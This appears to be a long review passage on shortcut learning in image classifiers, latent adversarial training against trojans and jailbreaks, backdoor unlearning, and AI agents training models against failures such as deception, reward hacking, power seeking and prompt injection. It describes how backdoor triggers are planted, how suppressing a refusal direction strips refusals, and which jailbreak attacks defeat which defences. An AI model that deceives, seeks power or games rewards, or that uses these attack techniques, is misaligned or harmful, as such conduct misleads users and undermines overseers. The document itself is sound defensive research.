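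Large differences between environments in one shortcut do not help a model ignore another. Zhou and colleagues point out that environments can differ greatly in some misleading features and hardly at all in others. Suppose two hospitals use different scanners, but both put the same mark on scans of their sickest patients. Hospital labels could help a model ignore the scanner, but the mark would still look like a real sign of disease.

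## Images with two misleading cues when only one is labelled

Waterbirds was built with only one shortcut, so it can't show how correcting for one shortcut affects a model's reliance on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, and tested correction methods with labels for one, both or neither.

### UrbanCars

Every image shows a car in the middle, an object to its right and a scene behind them. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Li and colleagues pasted most urban cars onto alleys or crosswalks, next to fire hydrants or stop signs, and most country cars onto forest or field roads, next to cows or horses. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95).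 For each type of car, *GRIT* (2025) lists 3,610 such images, 190 where only the background misleads, 190 where only the object does, and 10 where both do.

Worst-group accuracy tends to reflect only the images where both cues mislead, so Li and colleagues added three measures. These record how far accuracy drops from its level on the usual training mix when only the background misleads (the background gap), when only the object does, and when both do. A model with ordinary training had 97.6% accuracy on the usual mix, with gaps of 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points respectively. The car and the other cue together usually outweigh a single misleading cue, but when both cues mislead, accuracy falls to 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

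### Labels for one cue or both

Li and colleagues tested four methods that depend on labels: group DRO, subsampling, domain-independent training and deep feature reweighting (DFR). Subsampling discards images until all listed groups are the same size. Domain-independent training fits a separate classifier for each value of the labelled cue. DFR retrains only the network's last layer on balanced data. The table leaves out DFR and gives accuracies in percent, calculated from the gaps.

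| Method | Labelled cue | Usual mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None in training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Domain-independent | Background | 94.7 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
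| Domain-independent | Object | 94.2 | 58.1 | 97.0 | 58.4 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

With labels for only one cue, all four methods got better on that cue and worse on the other. The gap on the unlabelled cue grew by about a fifth for DFR and almost quadrupled for subsampling with object labels. Subsampling kept 800 of the 8,000 images in that case. In those images, the object no longer predicted the car, but the background still matched it about 95% of the time.

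Accuracy falls only on images where the unlabelled cue alone misleads, which are 19 times as common in the training data as images where both cues mislead. A developer who had only background labels would probably not notice this drop. On a test set with both cues balanced, group DRO's accuracy on all images with a misleading background, whatever the object, rises from about 55% to 66%. Accuracy on images where both cues mislead also rises for every method, whichever cue is labelled.

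Labelling both cues helped much more with the hardest images than labelling one, but the methods still had drawbacks. Domain-independent training scored between 86% and 90% on every kind of image, but lost almost nine points on the usual mix. Subsampling had to cut every group to 10 images, which left 80 in all. A smaller gap can also make a method look better than it is. With both labels, group DRO narrowed the background gap from 15.3 points to 10.9, even though it was slightly less accurate than ordinary training on images with a misleading background. The gap shrank because accuracy on the usual mix fell further.

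### Why the unlabelled cue does more harm

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the pattern with a simple model of a classifier that adds up clues, as in the earlier example with the watermark. Give the real feature a weight s₀ and each shortcut j a weight sⱼ. If the real feature points the right way, the answer is right when

s₀ + Σ sⱼ (shortcuts that point the right way) − Σ sⱼ (shortcuts that mislead) > 0,

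where the sums run over the shortcuts that nobody has corrected. Correcting a shortcut sets its weight to zero. On images where that shortcut was helping, the total drops by sⱼ, and a right answer turns wrong if the total was positive but no larger than sⱼ. On images where every uncorrected shortcut misleads, correcting one can only raise the total. Worst-group accuracy over all combinations therefore never falls, while accuracy on particular groups can, as it did on UrbanCars.

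Alavi tested this by editing the training images so that a chosen cue became random. The test used a version of Waterbirds with a watermark added. When only the watermark was misleading, correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%. When only the background was misleading, correcting for the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2%. These losses are much smaller than on UrbanCars, and the bird is a stronger clue in this dataset, since ordinary training still got 66.5% right in the worst group.

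A harsher test used photographs of cats and dogs with eight planted cues, of which Alavi corrected four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on groups where the only misleading cues were among the other four. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups and rose in none. Here, training the model to ignore several shortcuts made it more vulnerable to others. But the network had no pretraining and could classify the animals themselves only about 73% of the time, so it had little else to rely on.

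### Labels for neither cue

JTT and environment inference (EIIL) use an early version of the model to guess which examples contradict a shortcut. On UrbanCars, the guesses depended on when Li and colleagues stopped training that version. The figures are again accuracies in percent.

| Method | Passes by first model | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
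| JTT | 1 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 55.8 |
| JTT | 2 | 71.3 | 89.3 | 42.5 |
| EIIL | 1 | 91.3 | 70.8 | 50.6 |
| EIIL | 2 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 45.9 |

After one pass through the data, the first model's answers agreed with the background on 82.6% of balanced validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After another pass, both figures were about 71%. Stopping the first model after one pass mostly reveals reliance on the background, so JTT corrects for that and makes reliance on the object worse. Stopping one pass later has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues trained the first model for 40 to 60 passes, the range used on Waterbirds, JTT did about as well as ordinary training.

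They also tried Learning from Failure, which increased reliance on the object, and a version with an extra biased network meant to catch the second shortcut, which did slightly worse on both cues than ordinary training. In all these runs they chose the final model by worst-group accuracy on validation images labelled for both cues, so the methods without training labels failed even though both shortcuts had been named for model selection. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) reports, from more than 5,000 trained models, that methods that infer groups do so less accurately when the model learns the shortcut late in training.

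### A watermark that nobody planted

ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, contains many pictures of cartons with a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the names or contacts of carton factories. Li and colleagues found that models use the watermark to recognize cartons. When they added a similar one to every validation image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on pictures of cartons rose by 40 points. Every model they tested, including those pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of images, lost accuracy, with an average drop of 10.7 points.

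The watermark is a retrospective test of an unnamed failure for models that existed before its discovery. One of these models was trained on photographs repainted in the style of other pictures, a known remedy for relying on texture. The watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, more than it did for the ordinary ResNet-50. The model's overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points, less than the ResNet-50's, but from only 60.1%. The remedy for texture gave no clear protection against the watermark.

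Li and colleagues then retrained the last layer of one network with different remedies. Training with repainted images narrowed the texture gap from 69.4 points to 64.0, but increased the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons from 30 points to 36. Training with random watermarks cut the overall loss caused by a watermark from 25.4 points to 5.8, but widened the background gap from 5.19 to 5.34. Li and colleagues count both as cases of a remedy for one shortcut amplifying another. Both are much weaker evidence than UrbanCars, because the validation set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so six points is three pictures, and the background gap changed by only 0.15 points.

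Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, starts from a list of kinds of shortcut. For each kind, developers need a way to edit images that changes the cue, such as swapping the background. The method trains a separate last layer on each kind of edited image and one on the originals. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows, and the method uses that estimate to weight the layers' answers. On UrbanCars, the gaps were 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. On ImageNet, the method reduced reliance on watermark, texture and background together. It doesn't need the cues labelled in individual images, but all the cues in these tests were on its list, and Li and colleagues leave unlisted kinds to future work.

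### How rankings change with what developers know

Yang and colleagues tested methods on 12 datasets, both with the attributes known in training and validation and with them known in neither. Without attributes, methods that balance groups have to balance classes instead. The table gives each method's rank and its worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over the datasets. CRT ("classifier retraining") retrains the last layer on balanced data. LISA blends pairs of examples, which it picks by group when the groups are known.

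| Method | Attributes known in both | Rank | Attributes known in neither | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 70.8 | 1 | 63.6 | 9 |
| CRT | 70.4 | 2 | 66.1 | 2 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 4 | 64.5 | 4 |
| LISA | 69.5 | 5 | 60.0 | 11 |
| DFR | 67.8 | 8 | 66.2 | 1 |
| JTT | 64.2 | 11 | 60.1 | 10 |
| Ordinary training | 62.0 | 13 | 59.9 | 13 |

Reweighting went from best to ninth, and DFR from eighth to best. A developer who picked a method from published results that used group labels could easily pick the wrong one for a problem without them. The averages are harder to compare, because Yang and colleagues chose the models in the first setting by their test accuracy, and the leading methods have similar averages in both settings.

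The benefit of retraining the last layer on balanced data also depended on the kind of failure. Compared with ordinary training, it raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with shortcuts and 11.9 points on those with unequal classes. It made no difference where some attributes were merely rare. It lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points where the test contained attribute values absent from training, which is the case closest to a failure nobody anticipated.

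Pretraining on more varied images, which doesn't require anyone to name a failure, sometimes helped more. With ordinary training and no attribute labels, one type of network reached 49.4% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds after pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that the effect was less even. They took a network of the same type, pretrained on the Instagram pictures, and retrained only its last layer. It lost far less accuracy on drawings and other renditions than an ordinary network did, but its background gap was almost twice as large, at 10.4 points compared with 5.4.

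A method can also improve worst-group accuracy while doing badly on a measure that nobody chose. When Yang and colleagues reweighted CelebA with known attributes, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% to 89.7%, but precision for the worse class fell from 76.4% to 63.2%. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. In medical screening, such a drop would mean many more false alarms.

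None of the three situations that Yang and colleagues distinguish matches UrbanCars with one labelled cue. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) add a setting with partial knowledge, where developers tune on some groups and the test covers all of them. They also prove that there is at least one group for which, if group DRO's list omits it, either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups or some model that is optimal for them does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training. The proof doesn't identify the group or quantify any harm.

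Their own method corrects a trained model only along the feature directions where the model gives the right answers low probability. It used no group information and had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. It gained 6.1 points over ordinary training on intensive-care records and 0.9 points on records of heart patients. Other recent work still relies on group labels for tuning. *ProME* (2026), for example, infers environments for training but selects models on labelled validation data.

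### Searching for weak groups and describing them

Developers who don't know what to label can use software to search for it. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) notes that a search without safeguards turns up small subgroups on which the model seems to perform badly only by chance. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), early methods for images grouped a model's similar errors and described each group in words. A person then decides what the images in a group have in common, a step that *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) evaluates with human participants.

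A description can fit a set of misclassified images without identifying a group on which the model does poorly. Suppose the software gathers twenty misclassified gulls, all standing in fog. The model may still do well on gulls in fog generally, since the software picked only images the model got wrong. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models often do not underperform on the full group a description covers.

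Researchers can measure how often a search succeeds only if they already know which groups are weak. *Domino* (2022) counts a search as successful if, for every known weak group, it returns a set that identifies that group precisely enough. Success rates therefore cover only named failures, usually ones that researchers planted. *GH-ESD* (2025) offers a more realistic benchmark, in which experts marked real failures of object detectors.

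Alavi's system uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to name shortcuts from a classifier's mistakes:

1. For each class, collect images that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong, and images that it gets right with confidence.
2. Have the vision-language model caption both sets, and look for concepts that are significantly more common in one.
3. Have a language model merge these into hypotheses and discard any about the object itself.
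4. Edit images to add or remove the suspected cue, and keep the hypothesis if this changes the classifier's scores more than an irrelevant edit does.

The system named the planted shortcut on four of five datasets under the lenient rule of a keyword test fixed in advance, and on two of five under the strict rule. Plurals caused most of the strict misses. On UrbanCars, it named both the background and the object. At first it also wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 irrelevant edits, such as exchanging one background for another of the same type. Comparing each edit with a closer placebo removed these false alarms, but Alavi introduced that comparison after seeing the results. The datasets are well known, so the language models may have read about their shortcuts. On a language task, the same approach confirmed only features of style.

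Once the system has a name for the shortcut, repairing the model depends on the edits. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 20.0% with ordinary training and 94.1% when the system could choose from the benchmark's own editing tools, compared with 80.5% for group DRO with labels. With edits from an image generator, it was 72.0%. On CelebA, generated edits did not help (42.8%, against 44.8% for ordinary training), partly because a check on their quality rejected the direct gender edit. Accepting bad edits can also lower accuracy. On Waterbirds with the watermark, when only the background was corrected and 5% of the accepted edits had swapped the bird undetected, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

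Shortcuts can also be harder to find when a classifier uses several at once. With eight planted cues, testing whether changing one cue flipped the classifier's answer found nothing in three of five runs, because the other cues kept the answer the same. Measuring the change in the classifier's score instead found all eight.

Researchers now use models to search for failures in vision-language models. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a questioner to ask about images in ways that draw wrong answers, adapting its questions to the model's earlier replies. Manual searches had previously found weaknesses such as poor counting. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a stronger model stress-tests a small one and catalogues its weaknesses, recording how severe each one is and which questions expose it. The developers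 seeded the catalogue with failures they had already found and others typical of small models, so even this search starts from named failures.

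## Latent adversarial training: defending against attacks missing from the training data

Software that searches for a classifier's weak groups leaves the repair until afterwards. Adversarial training does both at once. At every update, an algorithm looks for a small change to the input that makes the model fail, and the model then trains on the changed input. (The adversary here is this search, not a second network as in attribute removal.) The objective is

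min over θ of Σ max over δᵢ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

where δᵢ is the change to example i and ε limits its size, so that the correct answer stays the same. For images, the limit often applies to the change in any single pixel.

Whoever chooses the limit also chooses which attack the model is trained against, and so has already named the failure. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained image classifiers against one attack and tested them on others, such as artificial fog, snow and warping. They scored each model's accuracy under an attack relative to the best accuracy they could reach by training on that attack.

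| Training | Accuracy without attack | Score on pixel changes | Mean score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Against pixel changes, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Against pixel changes, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The models gained some protection against attacks that were not used in training. But stronger training raised their scores on the training attack and lowered their scores on the others. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that a trade-off between robustness to different types of attack is unavoidable in one simple statistical setting. Even when they trained a model on handwritten digits against three attacks together, it reached only 50% accuracy under attack.

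### Moving the attack inside the network

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, apply the change to the network's internal activity instead. They split the network at one layer. The part before it, f, turns an input into activations, and the part after it, g, turns those activations into an output. The objective becomes

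min over θ of Σ max over δᵢ of ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ now covers the parameters of both parts. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run ordinary examples through f and keep the activations.
2. Find, by gradient steps, the change δ within the limit that most raises the loss.
3. Add δ to the activations, run them through g, and update the network to give the correct output anyway.

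Casper and colleagues change the model's activations only during training. They want the model to withstand inputs that nobody thought of during development, rather than attackers with access to the network's internals.

A trojan, or backdoor, shows why this could work. To plant one, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model gives an output the attacker chose when a certain trigger appears in the input. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss the problem, and developers can't train on the trigger because they don't know it.

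Suppose a classifier is right whenever the score 2 + wt is positive. The internal unit t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and tampering has set w to −5. On clean data t is always 0, so the score is 2. The gradient for w is proportional to t, so it is also 0, and ordinary training on clean data won't change w. Now suppose the adversary can change t directly by up to 1, which requires finding the unit but not the trigger. It sets t to 1, the score drops to −3, and w gets a gradient. The worst score the adversary can produce is 2 − |w|, so the loss is lowest when w is 0 and the trigger has no effect.

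A real network spreads its response to a trigger over many units, and the change that most raises the loss may have nothing to do with the trigger. Also, no input can produce some internal states, so part of the training goes into situations that can't arise. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the method removes real trojans.

### Planted trojans and held-out attacks

Casper and colleagues fine-tuned each model on tampered data to plant eight trojans, then fine-tuned it on clean data by one of three methods: latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training, or random changes to the activations as a control. They tried several values of ε and tested the models at several points in training. From the results, they drew a curve of each method's best trade-offs between performance on clean data and robustness, then compared how much each method increased the area under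 the curve.

In image classification, four of the trojan triggers were small patches pasted onto the picture and four were natural features already present in some pictures. The 18 held-out attacks came from a later version of Kang and colleagues' collection. Every point on the best trade-off curves came from latent training. Its improvement was 68% larger than that of ordinary adversarial training for both the held-out attacks and the patch trojans, but only 1.5% larger for the natural-feature trojans. Ordinary adversarial training made most models less robust to the held-out attacks.

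The text classifier had to recognize passages in which someone is injured. Each trojan was one mislabelled sentence, repeated 250 times in the tampered data. The held-out attacks were passages that people had written to fool such a classifier. Latent training did better than the rival method by 1.1% on the attacks and 1.0% on the trojans. Gradient steps can't adjust words directly, so the rival method changed the word embeddings at the start of the network. These embeddings are already a kind of internal activity, which may be why the two methods had such similar results.

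For text generation, Casper and colleagues used Meta's chat model Llama-2-7b-chat. They planted trojans that linked a keyword to a nonsensical sentence, and trained the model on 10,000 undesirable answers that it would later have to unlearn. They did this with two datasets.

| Dataset | Unlearning undesirable text | Removing trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | No clear difference | Latent training better |
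| BeaverTails | Latent training better | Embedding training better |

The trojans were the same in both cases, so the clean-up data determined which method removed them better. With some settings, all three methods, including the random changes, left a trojan more firmly embedded than before, and a developer who didn't know the trigger would have no way to notice this.

### What developers still have to choose

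Latent adversarial training needs no example of the failure, but it needs a correct output for every training input. If the people who wrote those outputs favored flattery, the adversary would push the model away from flattery, and the training would teach the model to flatter anyway.

The developer also has to choose the layer and the limit ε. Casper and colleagues report that results depend heavily on the layer, and that they know of no principled way to set the limit. They tried several layers and looked for ones that performed well on both clean data and robustness tests. For the text classifier, their published comparison of layers used the same human-written attacks as the main test. Those attacks were held out of training but not fully out of tuning, much like the group-labelled validation images that Just Train Twice relies on. The trade-off curves raise a similar problem, since a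 developer has to choose one model from the curve to release without knowing how it will perform against an unknown attack.

Later work offers rules of thumb for choosing which layers to change. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) recommends avoiding very late layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) settled on changing four layers spaced evenly through the network.

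### Naming the harmful behaviour again

Sheshadri and colleagues also changed what the adversary aims for. In the original method, it pushes the model away from the correct output in any direction. In their targeted version, it pushes towards a particular bad output ỹᵢ, by solving

min over δᵢ of ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

The model then trains to give the good answer and avoid the bad one while the change is in place. This requires examples of the bad behaviour, such as harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer.

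They tested Llama-3-8B, another Meta chat model, with plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak, none of which they had used in training. The combined method in the last row changes both word embeddings and deeper activations. Figures are percentages.

| Training | Mean attack success | Most successful attack | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6 | 48.8 | 63.8 |
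| Refusal training | 6.0 | 14.3 | 63.9 |
| Refusal training with targeted changes | 1.8 | 6.8 | 61.3 |

Training against an untargeted adversary hurt general performance less. Its protection was similar or slightly weaker against most of the attacks, but much weaker against two. Even this version required someone to name the harm, because its training data still paired harmful requests with refusals.

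To test the method on trojans, Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had tampered with so that a secret phrase made them answer harmfully. They trained each model to prefer harmless answers, without using the phrase or the model's own triggered answers. A separate model then scored the results, giving safer answers higher scores. For one model, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after targeted latent training. The weakest result for targeted latent training was a rise from −4.6 to 0.0, compared with −4.3 after ordinary preference training. The training did not specify the trigger, but it did specify the general kind of bad answer to prevent. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a trojan whose effect lay outside the harmful text they trained on.

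Targeted latent training also made deleted knowledge somewhat harder to restore. After several methods had removed knowledge of biology and computer security, repeated retraining on two examples recovered an average of 75% of the lost performance, compared with 60% when latent training was added to those methods.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing a known trigger also removes unknown ones. They used six language models containing up to eight trojans each. The trojans made a model switch to French or German, turn positive or negative, write in capitals or lower case, or print a fixed sentence. The researchers trained the model to ignore one trigger and tested the rest.

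In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German trojan or either of the letter-case trojans also disabled the French one, but removing one of the fixed-sentence trojans barely affected it. The fixed-sentence trojans survived almost every attempt to remove another kind, and training on clean text alone removed none of the trojans. Removing one trojan also disabled another when it changed the network's activity in much the same way as removing the second directly would have.

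Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own trojans, as a kind of vaccination. But every trigger in the study consisted of three unusual words, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned only to ignore that pattern. An attacker could use a different one.

### How refusal is represented afterwards

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined how the untargeted method changes a model's internal activity. They compared Llama-2-7b-chat with two further-trained versions, one trained with changes to its embeddings and the other with changes to its fourth layer (latent training). In each model, they measured how activity differs between harmful and harmless requests. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences after latent training, compared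 with about 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training.

Abbas and colleagues expected latent training to spread refusal out, but it concentrated it instead. This makes refusal easier to remove for someone with access to the model's internals. When they suppressed each model's own refusal direction, the latent-trained model still refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for the embedding-trained model. The confidence intervals for the latent-trained and original models overlap, so the clear result is that embedding training held up better. Suppressing the latent-trained model's direction also reduced refusals the most in all three models.

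This result comes from one small model and one kind of attack, and Casper and colleagues never claimed to protect against people who can edit activations. However, anyone can edit the activations of a model whose weights are public.

### Attacks that still get through

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on Llama-3-8B, including the targeted latent method. One of their five attacks writes natural-sounding requests using a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given answer. The other four include plain requests and automated rewording. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful behaviours that each attack brought out.

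| Defence | Most successful of four other attacks | Generated prompts | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Targeted latent training | 15 | 94 | 94 |
| Training on reworded prompts and embedding changes | 4 | 77 | 77 |
| Training on generated prompts only | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Training on generated prompts and embedding changes | 8 | 32 | 36 |

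The third row is a method from *MixAT* (2025), which had already warned that embedding and latent training give limited protection against varied attacks in ordinary text. Hu and colleagues explain the failure by separating two sources of error. Latent training searches thoroughly around each training prompt, but the prompts cover only a small part of what people can write, so a request worded quite differently may lie outside every region searched.

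Their own method, in the last row, covers more of the language by generating 1,600 extra training prompts. These came from the same kind of generator as the attack that defeated the other defences, so this method was defending against an attack that had already been named. The benefit of naming it was narrow. In the fourth row, training on generated prompts alone worked well against generated prompts but left the model vulnerable to random variations of a request.

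Latent adversarial training can also work without any harmful requests in its training data. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) trained models to agree with 45 statements of good character traits, such as choosing one's words with care, and to disagree with 21 statements of bad ones, while an adversary changed the models' activations. On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 21% to 2%, and the error rate on unfamiliar collections of harmful requests fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. On Llama-2-7b-chat, attack success fell only from 17% to 14%. The content of the statements mattered, since one attack succeeded more often against a Llama 3 model trained with the desired answers reversed than against the original model.

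The bad traits included malice and sycophancy, so the training used broad names for some failures. Both models had already had safety training, and the statements may have strengthened existing refusals. On harmless prompts designed to look harmful, the new Llama 3 model refused 97.3% of the time, compared with 99.6% for targeted latent training. It still answered 99% of ordinary requests, but part of its resistance to unfamiliar attacks may come from refusing almost anything that sounds dangerous.

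## Automated researchers training models against ten benchmarked failures

People designed all the defences described so far, even where an algorithm searched for the attacks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the design work to AI agents. The agents invent training methods, try them on small language models and build on whatever scores well. They can make more than a hundred attempts in two days, but only against a failure that someone has already found a way to score.

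### From a named failure to a training method

Each run deals with one failure. Four agents first survey the published research on it. Five others, all using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. Read the survey, the other agents' results and a leaderboard.
2. Choose a method and describe it in a short paper before training anything.
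3. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or imitate a stronger model.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. Post the score and start again.

The agents' instructions define the failure as a specific behaviour. They list the three to five benchmarks that determine the score, with the model's current result on each and a hint for improving it. They omit the test questions and don't identify a further benchmark that Chen and colleagues hold back for later. The table lists the ten failures, the share of the gap to a perfect score that the best method closed, and the setting of the held-out test.

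| Failure | What counts as failing | Gap closed | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% | Text-adventure games |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model otherwise calls false | 82% | New situations that reward deceit |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% | An agent using tools |
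| Jailbreaks | Answering harmful requests in disguise | 67% | An unfamiliar kind of jailbreak |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% | Scenes with two people |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it doesn't belong | 57% | A different privacy law |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% | New games from the same collection |
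| Hallucination | Claims that the given source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | Conversations built on a false premise |

The best method for reducing deception closely follows the description of the failure it targets. It trains the model to give its ordinary answer to a factual question even when the user offers a tip for a different one. It also uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true or false, and trains the model to correct only the false one. Without these pairs, the model might learn to contradict every statement.

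### Why narrow fixes score badly

On each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

c = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀),

where s₀ is the model's result before the agents train it and s is its result afterwards. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean over k benchmarks,

(c₁ × c₂ × … × c_k)^(1/k),

and it is zero if the model fails to improve on any of them.

Suppose one method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, while another closes 40% on all three. The first method has the higher arithmetic mean, 60% to 40%, but its geometric mean is zero. Even if it closed 1% of the gap on the third benchmark, its geometric mean would be only 20%.

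The same thing happened on sycophancy when Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning on public data. The best method closed 41.0% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.5% on another, and its overall score was 6.0%. Letting the agents construct their own data didn't help (4.5%). Letting them also train the model towards the outputs of a frozen copy of itself raised the score to 18.7%, so in this one case the training objective mattered more than the data. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4%.

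A method also fails if it significantly lowers the model's results in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. But the instruction-following check uses 200 prompts, so it detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but ten out of ten probably isn't. Anthropic's short account of the study is therefore too favourable in describing the fixes as "without degrading capabilities".

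### The same failures in new settings

For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-ranked method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then selected, from the leading methods for each failure, the one with the best held-out result, which turned that benchmark into a validation set. They tested the selected methods with Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios for another and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Models trained with these methods did better than the original models for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used.

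All of these test a named failure in a new setting, like the jailbreaks held out of latent adversarial training. Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents optimized. They consider lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie to have different mechanisms, so they would not test a fix for one on the other. The Petri auditor likewise starts from a description of the failure and invents situations that might bring it out. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a fix works beyond the wording of its benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether a model that has stopped lying under pressure would still lie when told to.

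Even within a named failure, a higher benchmark score didn't always mean a better audit. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on two leaderboards:

| Method audited | Deception, audit score (lower is safer) | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

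Methods in the middle of the leaderboard already achieved nearly all of the improvement, and the worst method for reducing deception left the model less honest than before. Chen and colleagues audited too few methods to tell whether progress stops beyond the middle or only slows down.

### Optimizing a single benchmark

To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection with a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, taken from an online game in which players attack and defend a model, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%. The negative figure means the model became easier to attack.

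Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to its benchmark, but their chart shows that it also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the agentic test held out in the main experiment. Anyone who had held out only InjecAgent would have concluded that training on one benchmark generalizes very well. A single held-out benchmark is weak evidence because a fix can work on a quite different format and still fail on a more similar one.

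The jailbreak experiment was larger. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same model, each team optimizing one benchmark. Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them, and 405 passed the checks on capabilities and on refusing harmless requests. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Almost none of this improvement carried over to other measures. When Chen and colleagues scored each team's best method on three measures the team had not optimized, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team, on a scale from 0 to 1. One measure rose and two fell.

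That average is hard to interpret because one of its three measures is the share of harmless prompts the model answers, as Chen and colleagues note under their chart. A model that refused more often would improve on the other two measures, which track resistance to jailbreaks, and get worse on this one, and the changes could cancel out. Still, if two of the three measures fell, at least one of the jailbreak measures must have fallen.

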